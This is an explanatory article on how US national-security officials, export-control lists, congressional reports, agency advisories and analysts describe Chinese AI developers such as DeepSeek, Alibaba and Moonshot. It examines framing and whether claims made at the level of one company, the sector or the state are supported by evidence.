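# How US National Security and Export-Control Policy Describes Chinese AI Developers

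## The companies, the US control lists and the idea of framing

Chinese AI developers are companies and research institutes in China that train their own large AI models, the systems behind chatbots, coding assistants and software agents. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are among the best known abroad. US officials, members of Congress, policy analysts and rival American companies often describe these developers as a threat to national security. Some descriptions concern something a named company did, while others concern "China" or "the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party), as though the developers and their government were a single actor.

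Five claims recur: that the models are unsafe, that the companies serve the state and its military, that they copy American models, that they are close behind the American leaders, and that they want to win a race. Some US export controls (the rules on which goods and technology may go abroad, and to whom) restrict a company by name, while others restrict every company headquartered in China. Whether a claim is about one company or all Chinese companies therefore has practical consequences.

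### The developers

Compute is the computing power used to train and run a model, which in practice means specialised chips in data centres. Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones, but Chinese companies are accused of distilling other developers' models. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training. If the developer publishes them, the model is open-weight, and other developers can download and adapt the parameters, as Hindustan Times' *Moonshot AI plans Hong Kong IPO* explains. They can also run the model on their own machines without sending anything to the company that made it.

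| Developer | Founded | Ownership and listing, late 2026 | Main models | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2023 | Private; founder in control | DeepSeek V and R | Yes |
| Alibaba | 1999 | Listed in New York and Hong Kong | Qwen | Mostly |
| Moonshot AI | 2023 | Private; plans a Hong Kong listing in early 2027 | Kimi | Mostly |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 2019 | Listed in Hong Kong since January 2026 | GLM | Mostly |
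| MiniMax | 2021 | Listed in Hong Kong since January 2026 | MiniMax M | Mostly |
| StepFun | 2023 | Private; seeking a Hong Kong listing | Step | Mostly |
| ByteDance | 2012 | Private; investors, founder and staff | Doubao, Seed | Some |
| Baidu | 2000 | Listed in New York and Hong Kong | ERNIE | Some |
| Tencent | 1998 | Listed in Hong Kong | Hunyuan | Some |
| Huawei | 1987 | Private; employee shareholding scheme | Pangu | Some |
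| iFlytek | 1999 | Listed in Shenzhen | Spark | Few |
| SenseTime | 2014 | Listed in Hong Kong | SenseNova | Some |

The table omits some Chinese AI developers, such as the phone maker Xiaomi, which also trains competitive models. A Bank of America analyst in Mint's *China AI Model Stocks' $150 Billion Drop Shows No Sign of Easing* put the number of Chinese AI labs at more than ten and expected mergers or failures. Among the companies in the first six rows, Alibaba runs online shops and a cloud business as well as the Qwen team, while the other five do little except build and sell models. An allegation about "Alibaba" may therefore concern a part of the company that has nothing to do with Qwen.

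Ownership is more complicated than a table can show. Liang Wenfeng launched DeepSeek with money from his own hedge fund, High-Flyer (Griessel, 2026, *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?*). Outside investors came in only in mid-2026, and on unusual terms. According to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China's most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*, Liang had held nearly 90 per cent of the company, and most of the new investors had to put their money into a partnership that he manages. A government-backed AI fund invested about $150 million directly, which bought at most 0.3 per cent of the company at a valuation of over $50 billion. But the fund kept its voting rights, unlike the other outside investors, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. Griessel puts the latest round at $15 billion, about twice the $7.4 billion raised in June,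 so there may have been a later round with its own terms.

Yang Zhilin, a former Tsinghua University professor who had worked at Meta and Google, founded Moonshot with backing from Alibaba and Tencent, according to The Straits Times' *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027*. The state-owned carrier China Mobile invested in a later round. Moonshot had to move its incorporation from offshore to China before it could file for a listing, according to two people cited by Reuters in The Straits Times' *Chinese AI firm Moonshot files confidentially for Hong Kong IPO, sources say*. StepFun's founder, Jiang Daxin, is a former Microsoft vice-president, and its early investors include Tencent and state-backed funds from Shanghai, wallstreet-online's *Nächster KI-Milliardenstar vor IPO* reports. Tencent has invested in three start-ups that compete with its own models, and all three have also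 received some state money.

### What the US lists forbid

News reports use "blacklist" for several different government lists. Three departments keep the ones relevant here, and each list restricts a different kind of transaction.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls. Its Entity List names foreign organisations to which nobody may send specified US-controlled goods, software or technology without a licence. The scope varies by entry, and BIS usually reviews licence applications with a presumption of denial, according to its *Entity List FAQs* (2016). The list governs only exports, so a US company may have other dealings with a listed firm, though BIS advises caution. The list also does not in itself stop an American from downloading a model that the firm has published.

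To list a company, an interagency committee has to conclude that its activities are contrary to US national security or foreign policy. This test is wider than whether the company broke the export rules, so a listing does not amount to a finding that it did. Absence from the list is just as hard to interpret. In June 2026, Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that the committee had approved adding DeepSeek, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

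An Entity List entry also covers only the legal entity it names. Separate subsidiaries and parent companies are not covered unless BIS lists them too. So when the Commerce Department listed Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, as CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* describes, the entry did not by itself restrict Alibaba. BIS has written a rule that would extend the restrictions to foreign companies that are at least 50% owned by listed parties. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* calls it a "tectonic shift" for exporters, who would have to research their customers' owners as well as their customers' names. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postpones the rule to 10 January 2027.

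The Pentagon's 1260H list, named after a section of a 2021 defence law, identifies "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States. It covers companies with ties of ownership, control or affiliation to certain military, security and other government bodies. It also covers contributors to "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of using civilian companies and research for military ends, and military resources for civilian ends. *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, says the list at first served mainly to embarrass the companies on it. Congress has since added restrictions. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon may not sign or renew procurement contracts with listed companies, and from 30 June 2027 it may not buy goods or services that include theirs, with an exception for components. Private American firms and consumers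 may still trade with listed companies. As with the Entity List, a company's absence does little to show that it lacks military ties. For example, the Pentagon removed ten entities in June 2026 because they did not operate in the United States.

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) lists companies linked to China's defence or surveillance-technology sectors, and Americans may not buy or sell their publicly traded securities, even through an index fund. OFAC's *Chinese Military Companies Sanctions* says that investors may keep existing holdings after the grace period for selling ends, and that trade in goods and services with the companies remains legal. Companies on the Pentagon's 1260H list are not automatically added to the Treasury's, but Congress has told the president to report within two years on whether they qualify. WilmerHale notes that the answer could matter a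 good deal to Alibaba and Baidu, whose securities trade in New York. The Treasury list would have little effect on a company without traded securities, such as DeepSeek, though separate rules restrict American investment in China.

The newest important control uses a headquarters test instead of a list of companies. It depends on where a company or its parent is based, regardless of what the company has done. In November 2026 BIS began to require a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that they will go into a data centre providing large amounts of compute to companies that are headquartered in China or certain other places, or have an ultimate parent there. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the details.

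### Framing and securitisation

The most widely used definition of framing comes from the political scientist Robert Entman's 1993 article, *Framing: Toward Clarification of a Fractured Paradigm*. Entman defines framing a subject as picking out some of its features and making them prominent to promote a particular view of what the problem is, who or what caused it, how to judge it morally, or what to do about it.

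Securitisation is a narrower idea. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed it in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In a "securitising move", a speaker presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something the audience values, typically the state, and therefore claims the right to take measures that ordinary politics would not allow. The issue is securitised only when the audience accepts the claim.

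Here is an invented sentence about an invented company, Heron AI: "Heron AI, from Communist-ruled China, is flooding America with free software, and unless Congress bans it now the United States will not survive as a free country."

The underlying facts might be that Heron published an open-weight model and many Americans downloaded it. The speaker mentions Heron's home country and the model's price, but not that users can run the model offline or that American companies also publish open weights. "Flooding" presents downloads that people chose to make as something that happened to the country. The speaker casts the Party as the culprit without attributing any act to it, and offers a ban as the remedy. The part of the sentence up to "free software" is framing on its own. The rest makes the securitising move by presenting a software product as a matter of national survival and using "now"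 to leave no time for the usual hearings and trade-offs.

The two concepts help separate the facts in a description from the conclusions that its wording encourages. Neither can show whether a statement is true. Calling Heron "a start-up that shares its research with the world" would also be framing, and some threats to survival are real.

In June 2026 the Pentagon put Alibaba on the 1260H list, saying the company strengthens China's defence industrial base through its affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, according to WNYC's *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and car maker BYD*. Fortune (2026) summarised the result as a US declaration that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent are aiding China's armed forces. A reader of that summary would probably picture weapons work, but the Pentagon's stated reason for listing Alibaba was its tie to a civilian ministry.

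The creation of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party in January 2023 came with language closer to securitisation. *Who's Afraid of the PRC?* (Kuntz, 2024) quotes the op-ed in which two leading Republicans announced the committee and accused Xi Jinping of seeking the "destruction of our international leadership, and the subversion of our institutions". Kuntz, who works in technology-policy consulting, complains that American politicians seldom say exactly what they fear from a China equipped with AI. The complaint is fair, because a fear is hard to check against evidence when no one explains how the harm would come about.

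### Company, sector and state

A claim about Chinese AI can be about one company, about the Chinese AI sector, or about China as a state. Speakers often switch between these levels within a sentence, but evidence for a claim at one level does not by itself support a claim at another.

The Straits Times reports, for example, that senior US officials allege Moonshot used restricted Nvidia chips and distilled the models of the American developer Anthropic, and that Moonshot disputes that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model. Even if the officials are right on every point, that would establish something only about Moonshot. To conclude that Chinese developers in general copy American models, one would need to know how many others do it and how much of their performance comes from it. A handful of known cases is a poor guide because investigators look hardest at companies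 whose success has drawn attention, and those companies may not be typical. Since a company can copy a rival for ordinary commercial reasons, concluding that China as a state is copying American AI would require evidence that the government ordered the copying, paid for it or knowingly made use of it.

A Chinese AI developer can be at odds with its own government. The Straits Times, citing The Information, reported that Chinese regulators opened a data-security investigation into DeepSeek and Moonshot in 2026. This fits poorly with the view that the companies and the state are a single actor, although a state may also investigate companies that serve it.

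Some evidence applies to the whole sector. A Chinese law that obliges every company to assist the security services would be relevant to all twelve developers in the table. It would show what the state can demand, but not whether the state had demanded anything of a particular developer, such as MiniMax.

There is still a serious argument for generalising. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, a master's thesis at Oxford, starts from distinguishability, which is how easily an outside state can tell civilian from military uses of a technology. Kot argues that this depends on the country as well as the technology. Where private firms are subordinate to the state, and civilian and military industry are closely integrated, a foreign government cannot be confident that a civilian product will stay civilian. Kot gives this as part of the reason Washington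 moved from restricting particular users towards restricting the country, but warns that the theory rests on a single case.

If Kot is right, an official who cannot tell the companies apart may have good reason to restrict them all. That reason would be the official's uncertainty about what each company does, which is not evidence that any particular company has done anything.

### Timeline

- July 2017: China's State Council issues a national AI plan that aims for world leadership by 2030.
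- 7 October 2022: The United States restricts exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
- January 2023: The House of Representatives creates its Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party.
- January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1, a low-cost open-weight model that unsettles American technology shares.
- 8 June 2026: The Pentagon adds Alibaba and Baidu to the 1260H list.
- 17 July 2026: Moonshot launches Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivals leading American systems on some measures.
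- 19 November 2026: The BIS rule on remote access to compute, with its headquarters test, takes effect.
- 23 November 2026: The Commerce Department adds Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary to the Entity List.

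## How official documents and policy analysts describe the companies

When writers switch between discussing a company, the sector and the state, the grammatical subject of the sentence often shows the change. "DeepSeek copied the model" is about one company, while "China is catching up" doesn't make clear who is meant.

Policy writers were describing "China" as a single AI competitor before several of the companies now covered by that term existed. In 2021, two years before Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence warned in its final report that China could overtake the United States as the world's AI leader within a decade. Congress had created the commission, and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired it.

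The table below compares six more recent texts. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP published "DeepSeek Unmasked", an investigation of one company. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) set out the Trump administration's general AI strategy that July. In December the Pentagon sent Congress its annual report on China's armed forces, and DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025) quotes its passages on AI. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) released its Annual Threat Assessment in March 2026. In June Feith (2026), a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, argued for stricter export controls in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, *AI and the American Dream*. The newest text, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against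 U.S. AI Companies* (2026), is a warning about distillation from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI.

| Text | Grammatical subject | Alleged conduct or aim | Certainty of the wording | Evidence cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House Select Committee on the CCP, April 2025 | DeepSeek; sometimes "the PRC" or "Beijing" | Sends user data to China, censors answers, copies US models, runs on restricted chips | Ranges from "reportedly" to "it is evident" | 43 footnotes, many to news reports; company filings; a statement from OpenAI |
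| White House, July 2025 | The United States; "foreign adversaries"; models from China | Adversaries will soon have the dangerous capabilities that American models have now | No hedge on the race; "likely" on capabilities | An inference from America's own models |
| Pentagon, December 2025, quoted by DefenseScoop | China's "commercial and academic AI sectors"; the Chinese military | The sectors narrow the gap with US models and support military research | No hedge | None with the AI passage |
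| U.S. Intelligence Community, March 2026 | "China" | Aims to take the lead in AI by 2030; spreads AI at home and abroad | No hedge | None |
| Feith, June 2026 | "China", "Beijing", "Chinese labs" | Smuggle chips, rent them abroad, copy US models | Mostly no hedge; a range for smuggled chips | Footnotes on chips; a White House memo on copying |
| NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026 | Six named companies; "the China-based AI sector" | Distil US models on an industrial scale | No hedge on the companies; "likely" on the government's knowledge | Lists of the US models, with rough dates and means of access |

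Documents that make claims about broader subjects tend to give less evidence. The House committee and the three agencies name companies and give sources, products or dates for much of what they allege. The threat assessment and the Pentagon passage refer to "China" or its AI sector and give no sources, products or dates. Some of this has an innocent explanation, since intelligence agencies cannot publish their sources and the threat assessment has to cover topics from fentanyl to satellites in a few dozen pages. The claims may well be true, but a reader has no way to tell whether they apply to a particular company, such as StepFun.

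### "DeepSeek Unmasked"

The committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, released the report together on 16 April 2025, about three months after DeepSeek's R1 model appeared. The report concludes that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to China Mobile, which is on the Pentagon's 1260H list, and that it alters its answers to match Party propaganda, as Chinese law requires. It also concludes that DeepSeek is "highly likely" to have built its model by unlawful distillation and appears to run on Nvidia chips, including tens of thousands of a kind the United States now restricts.

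The committee gathered little of the evidence itself. About 19 of the 43 footnotes cite news reports, and most of the others cite laws, government lists, security firms and think tanks. The new material consists of Chinese corporate filings, a written statement from OpenAI and conversations with American industry leaders. OpenAI's statement deserves weight because the company is better placed than anyone else to know what DeepSeek's staff did with accounts on its service. The statement also needs independent checking, since OpenAI competes with DeepSeek and has an obvious interest in presenting its rival's success as copying.

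On several points, the committee's wording becomes firmer without new evidence to justify it. On user data, for example, the committee reports that researchers at Feroot Security found code in DeepSeek's web login page that links to China Mobile, and concedes that the extent of the data transmission "remains unconfirmed". Three paragraphs later, it says it is "evident" that the website and app are "a direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering". In between, it notes that US regulators barred China Mobile from the American market in 2019 and cites a finding that the app sends much of its data without proper encryption. Both are good reasons to worry about who could read the data, but neither is evidence that Chinese intelligence has collected any of it.

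As evidence of censorship, the committee cites a published test in which DeepSeek altered or suppressed 85 per cent of its answers on topics the Party considers sensitive. It then argues that, because outsiders cannot see how much control the state exerts, DeepSeek's outputs "must be assumed to serve Beijing's strategic interests". This is a stronger form of Kot's distinguishability argument. A cautious buyer might reasonably make this assumption, but it would apply equally to any Chinese developer whose dealings with the government are opaque, so it is not evidence about DeepSeek in particular.

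The committee states its distillation claim with three different levels of certainty. The section heading says "Potential Unauthorized Distillation", the finding says "highly likely", and the narrative states as fact that DeepSeek personnel "infiltrated" American models under aliases. The committee also calls the distillation "unlawful", which is a stretch on the evidence given. It quotes a rule from OpenAI's terms of use, which are a contract, and cites no statute or court decision on the point.

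A passage on chip smuggling has a similar problem. The committee writes that Singapore charged three people in connection with the illegal export of advanced Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. But in the headline of the article cited in the footnote, Reuters reported only that the three faced fraud charges, which media reports had linked to Nvidia chips.

*Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), the announcement by the House Select Committee on the CCP, goes further than the report itself. In it, Moolenaar calls the chatbot "a weapon in the Chinese Communist Party's arsenal". The report's 85 per cent figure for manipulated responses covers only sensitive topics, but the announcement applies it to all DeepSeek's responses, whatever the subject. The announcement also suggests that DeepSeek may have obtained more than 60,000 Nvidia chips by getting round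 export controls. The report takes that total from an estimate by the analytics firm SemiAnalysis, and half of the chips are H20s, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with US rules. According to *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying* (Huot-Marchand, 2025), Washington imposed a licence requirement on the H20 only the day before the announcement. The committee's recommendations still ask for the H20 to be controlled.

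A description of the place where a company operates can become a description of the company or its owner. The committee notes that DeepSeek operates in an "innovation corridor" in Hangzhou, which receives state subsidies and has official plans that invoke "Xi Jinping Thought", the Party's guiding ideology. The announcement instead describes DeepSeek's owner as "ideologically aligned with Xi Jinping Thought". Huot-Marchand's news analysis calls DeepSeek itself "state-subsidized" and treats the subsidy as a reason the authorities might obtain user data. DeepSeek may have received subsidies, but its location in a subsidised district does not establish that it did.

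The committee wants a ban on federal purchases of any AI model from China, wider controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and restrictions on remote access to computing power. It also asks for more money for BIS, rewards for whistleblowers, and chips that can verify their own location. None of these proposals singles out DeepSeek, the company under investigation, and the committee does not ask for it to be added to the Entity List.

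Some of the committee's findings support that breadth better than others. The findings on data and censorship rest partly on Chinese laws that bind every developer, so they lend some support to a general restriction. The findings on copying and chips concern DeepSeek's own alleged conduct, so a general remedy would also need evidence about other companies. The committee offers some such evidence on chips, from press reports about unnamed Chinese buyers, but none on copying.

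Huot-Marchand cited some dissenting views. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had warned policymakers a month earlier that it would be "a great mistake" to attribute DeepSeek's achievements to theft and propaganda, because the company had made genuine technical advances. The computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich pointed out that American AI companies also collect large amounts of personal data without explaining how they use it. This is a fair objection to the committee's tone, but it does not address the specific concern about which government could demand the data. Nvidia replied that it follows the US government's directions on exports "to the letter". DeepSeek did not respond to requests for comment.

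### The intelligence and Pentagon assessments

The AI pages of the 2026 threat assessment name no Chinese developer. They call China "the most capable competitor" and say it "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030". They also say China is spreading AI at home and abroad with the help of its talent pool, data, government funding and foreign partnerships. That sentence does not mention companies, though they presumably do much of this work.

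The agencies were slightly more guarded a year earlier. Dawn's *China poses top military, cyber threat to US* quotes the 2025 edition, which says China "almost certainly has" a national strategy to displace the United States by 2030. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which governs how the agencies express uncertainty, defines "almost certainly" as a probability of at least 95 per cent, so dropping the phrase changes the claim very little. China's 2017 national AI plan, which set a goal of world leadership by 2030, is public support for most of the claim, although "displace" is the agencies' word. This evidence concerns the government's ambitions and does not show what Moonshot or MiniMax is trying to do.

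The Pentagon's report is about the Chinese military, so it describes the companies in terms of their military role. According to the passage DefenseScoop quotes, China's "commercial and academic AI sectors" narrowed the gap with American models in 2024, and the armed forces use military-civil fusion to ensure that the country's AI "communities" give "robust, continuous support" to military research. The passage does not qualify "communities" with "some" or "many", so a literal reader would conclude that every Chinese AI company helps the military all the time.

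The Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025) names private rocket companies such as Landspace and Galactic Energy elsewhere in the report, and describes "many" of China's commercial firms as part of the military-civil fusion strategy. It also uses "probably" in claims about jammers, nuclear weapons and much else. Its sweeping sentence about AI therefore does not reflect a general rule against naming firms or hedging.

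Naming companies does not always make a passage more informative, however. DefenseScoop also quotes the 2024 edition, which names Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei as developers of generative AI for text, images, audio and video. This otherwise unremarkable description comes just after a complaint by Chinese military researchers that they lack the staff to produce convincing foreign-language propaganda, and a remark that generative AI might solve their problem. The order of the sentences suggests that the three companies supplied such a tool, but the Pentagon does not allege that any of them did.

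News coverage can link a company to a claim that was not about it. DefenseScoop illustrated its article on the 2025 report with a photograph of DeepSeek's logo in front of a Chinese flag, although the passages it quotes do not mention DeepSeek. The same article notes that the Pentagon had just begun to give its staff commercial AI from Google and would soon add xAI's models. Both countries' militaries are interested in commercial AI, so the distinctive part of the Pentagon's claim is that Chinese companies cannot refuse to cooperate.

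### Two shifts from named companies to a category

The AI Action Plan opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI, as quoted in *Noteworthy* (2025), an annotated edition by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). The passages on rivals give little space to Chinese companies. IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan* quotes a prediction that the risks in today's American models preview what "foreign adversaries will possess" before long. The prediction thus treats a private company's model as something an adversary state possesses.

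The plan also instructs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, to evaluate leading models from China for censorship and for agreement with Party talking points. It sets an ideological test for American developers too, saying that federal agencies should buy only from developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". That test applies to each developer separately, and any of them can pass it, whereas the CAISI evaluation applies to models because of their country of origin.

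CAISI followed the instruction by testing three models from DeepSeek against four from OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* has an accurate title, and its list of results, mostly unfavourable to DeepSeek, covers only that company's models, except for a point about the growing use of Chinese models in general. But it also quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who calls the exercise an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", says that DeepSeek trails far behind, and concludes that relying on "foreign AI" is dangerous.

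In three sentences, the subject widens from one company to an adversary's AI and then to all AI made outside the United States. CAISI did not test models from Alibaba, Moonshot or the French company Mistral in this exercise. A 2024 law treats ByteDance's apps as controlled by a foreign adversary, which would make "adversary" a defensible label for China. But three DeepSeek models are not a representative sample of Chinese AI, because a weakness in one developer's safety training may be absent from another's.

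The September 2026 advisory has more to support a general claim, because it names six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. But the NSA, CISA and FBI also write that "the China-based AI sector has turned to a comprehensive distillation strategy". The six are half of the developers in this reference's opening table, and the advisory does not name the other half: ByteDance, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, iFlytek and SenseTime. A company might be missing because the agencies looked and found nothing, had too little evidence to publish, or never looked. The agencies introduce the six with "including", so there may be others, but "six leading developers" would have matched the names and still conveyed alarm.

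The agencies' one important hedge, "likely", applies to the Chinese government's awareness of the distillation, not to the allegations against the companies. If the agencies follow their usual scale, "likely" means a 55 to 80 per cent chance that Beijing knew. Summarising the advisory as "China is stealing American AI" would drop the hedge and imply that the government took part, which the agencies did not allege in those sentences.

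Official descriptions of the companies can be broader or narrower than the measures that accompany them. The advisory's main recommendations are narrower than its language. The agencies advise American AI companies to detect suspicious accounts, subtly alter their responses when they suspect malicious distillation, and share information with one another. These measures depend on a customer's behavior and could catch a distiller from any country. The House committee, by contrast, investigated one company but proposed remedies for a whole country.

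### Analysts before Congress

Feith writes mainly about "China", "Chinese companies" and "Chinese labs". Feith names individual AI developers only when reporting that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have complained publicly about a shortage of advanced chips, and cites these complaints as evidence that export controls work. Feith also accuses "Chinese labs" of committing "the mass IP theft of the AI age" through distillation, but does not name any of them. When Feith testified, the three agencies had not yet published their list of six, but the House committee had made its accusation against DeepSeek more than a year earlier.

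Feith is much more exact about chips than about distillation. The testimony cites an estimate that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China through 2025, and it describes a federal indictment over servers worth $2.5 billion. The wide range shows how uncertain the smuggling estimate is, while the statement that Chinese labs distil "at scale" comes with no comparable indication of uncertainty.

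Feith mostly treats China as a single competitor, but distinguishes Chinese labs from part of the government to explain why China had received none of Nvidia's H200 chips by April 2026, even though Washington had agreed to allow sales. Feith suggests that some people in Beijing may want to force the labs to rely on Huawei's chips instead. On that account, the labs and part of the government want different things, and Huawei gains from the dispute.

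Two months earlier, the House committee had held a hearing titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, used similar terms, describing an "illicit campaign" by China to acquire American AI for the Party's authoritarian ends. Kyle Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, began differently in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, writing that China is building up every level of the industry, from chips to applications, and that its policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

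The word "policymakers" matters because a claim about what officials want leaves open what the founders of DeepSeek or Moonshot want, and the two may differ. "China wants AGI" and "China does not want AGI" both hide that possibility. Still, no analyst lists twelve companies in every sentence, since that would be tedious, and Chan uses the broader language at times. In the video *Why Washington fears China's open source AI*, Chan credits DeepSeek, Z.ai and the makers of Kimi with China's dominance in open models, but also calls the AI race "a contest between nations over global power and influence".

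### What academic studies of the language have found

A close reading of a few texts cannot show how common their language is. Several academic studies have examined more material, but most of that material predates the developers now at the centre of the debate.

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted statements into themes and found three recurring beliefs: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American AI companies advance the country's values and interests against foreign competitors, so restraining them would harm the country. Leach calls the third belief "AI nationalism".

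China appears in these hearings mostly as an example to avoid. One chief executive urged senators not to copy China's "state-driven" approach to regulation. An Nvidia executive asked them to balance safety against keeping the American lead. Senator Chris Coons worried that China was insisting on AI that reinforces the values of the Communist Party. In the passages Leach quotes, the speakers are arguing about how to regulate American companies and don't discuss any Chinese developer's conduct.

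Leach concludes that industry witnesses introduced such ideas and senators then took them up. The quotations fit that account but do not prove it. Leach presents representative examples and does not track how often each theme occurs or who raised it first, and a senator may have held the same view for years before the hearing. The paper is also openly critical of the technology industry, and it gives inconsistent figures for the industry's share of the witnesses, with ten of sixteen participants in one place and 21 witnesses in another.

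One content analysis coded the tone and main frame of 2,106 reports about Chinese digital technology in the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. Competition was the most common frame, at 48 per cent of reports, while threat accounted for 25 per cent, confrontation for 22 and cooperation for 5. Three quarters of the reports were neutral in tone. The *Times* was negative in 27 per cent of its reports and the *Journal* in 13 per cent. Reports most often adopted the frames of companies, at 43 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for governments.

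These results are milder than talk of a media campaign against China would suggest, but they are old. The stated period is 2016 to 2023, yet the yearly figures stop at 2020 and already add up to all 2,106 reports. The count therefore covers the dispute over Huawei and 5G networks but ends before DeepSeek, Moonshot or StepFun existed. It also includes reports on subjects such as blockchain and cloud computing, so it doesn't show how the two papers wrote about AI in particular.

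A 2020 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined more than 4,000 English-language articles about AI from a seven-year period. The number of articles that framed AI as a competition grew, but their share fell because the total number of articles about AI grew faster. Claims that "race" language is taking over should therefore be based on both the number and the share.

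*Yellow Techno-Peril* (McInerney, 2024) connects talk of a US–China AI arms race with anti-Chinese racial rhetoric and the idea of a "clash of civilizations". Its title adapts "yellow peril", an old racist image of East Asian people as a menace to the West. The official texts discussed here refer to a state, a party and companies, and they do not use openly racial terms. McInerney's argument still suggests that it is useful to ask whether a writer would accept the same inference about an American. "DeepSeek Unmasked" counts among DeepSeek's links to the Chinese state the fact that Liang studied under a professor whose research includes drone swarms. Many American engineers studied under professors with Pentagon funding, and few people would see that as a tie between their start-ups and the US armed forces. A defender of the committee could reply that a weak tie means more in China because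 the state has more power over its companies, but that reply depends mainly on the state's power, and the professor adds little to it.

Studies of framing cannot establish whether a description is true. When Coons said that China wants AI to reinforce the Party's values, he used a frame that Leach criticises, but he was also roughly right about Chinese law. The House committee cites rules that require AI-generated content to reflect "core socialist values". If a statement serves someone's interests or repeats an old stereotype, that is a reason to check it against other evidence, such as tests of the models, company records and export data.

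It is just as hard to show that the language caused a policy. Papageorgiou, Can and Vieira (2024) come closest to addressing the question in *China as a Threat and Balancing Behavior*. They apply an international relations theory that governments act together against the state they find most threatening, and that perceived hostility matters whether or not it is real. Western bans and export controls between 2017 and 2023 fit the theory well, but Papageorgiou and colleagues call their work a "plausibility probe", a preliminary step before a proper test. The same controls would fit an explanation based on commercial rivalry or domestic politics.

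To separate these explanations, a researcher would need records of how officials reached their decisions, or cases where the language stayed the same while the policy changed. The Nvidia H20 may be such a case. Feith recounts that the Trump administration blocked sales of the chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. That same month, the AI Action Plan called for denying advanced computing power to foreign adversaries.

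## Claims about the models: user data, censorship and security flaws

An official who calls DeepSeek unsafe may mean that its app sends personal data to China, that its model repeats the Chinese Communist Party's version of events, or that outsiders can easily get the model to do harmful things. The first problem depends on who runs the service, while the other two depend largely on how the developer trained the model. Someone who downloads DeepSeek's weights and runs them on a computer in the United States avoids sending data to China, but still gets whatever censorship and weak safeguards the training left in the model.

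### User data

DeepSeek runs its chatbot from servers in China, so whatever a user types goes there. Private security firms supplied more technical findings. Feroot discovered the China Mobile code in the login page. NowSecure found serious vulnerabilities in the iPhone app, according to TechRadar's *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) relied on concerns of this kind when it ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek in July 2026. According to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*, DHS warned that DeepSeek collects personal information when someone opens an account and may "fingerprint" the user, which would let it recognise the same device later from its technical details. DHS also warned that officials' prompts, combined with public data, could give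 China useful intelligence about Americans. Outlook India's *US Orders Removal Of DeepSeek From Federal Agency Systems* notes that these risks do not establish that DeepSeek has passed on any government data.

Some press coverage of the House committee's 2025 report went further than the report did. Taipei Times wrote that DeepSeek channels American users' information "directly to the CCP" through infrastructure connected to China Mobile. The committee had conceded that nobody had confirmed how much data was transmitted, and China Mobile is a state-owned phone company distinct from the Party.

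The login code and the iPhone flaws are findings about DeepSeek alone, and Moonshot's or MiniMax's app might be better or worse. The worry about servers in China applies to any service that a Chinese company hosts there. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* notes that DHS's concerns about privacy and mass data collection could also apply to American models.

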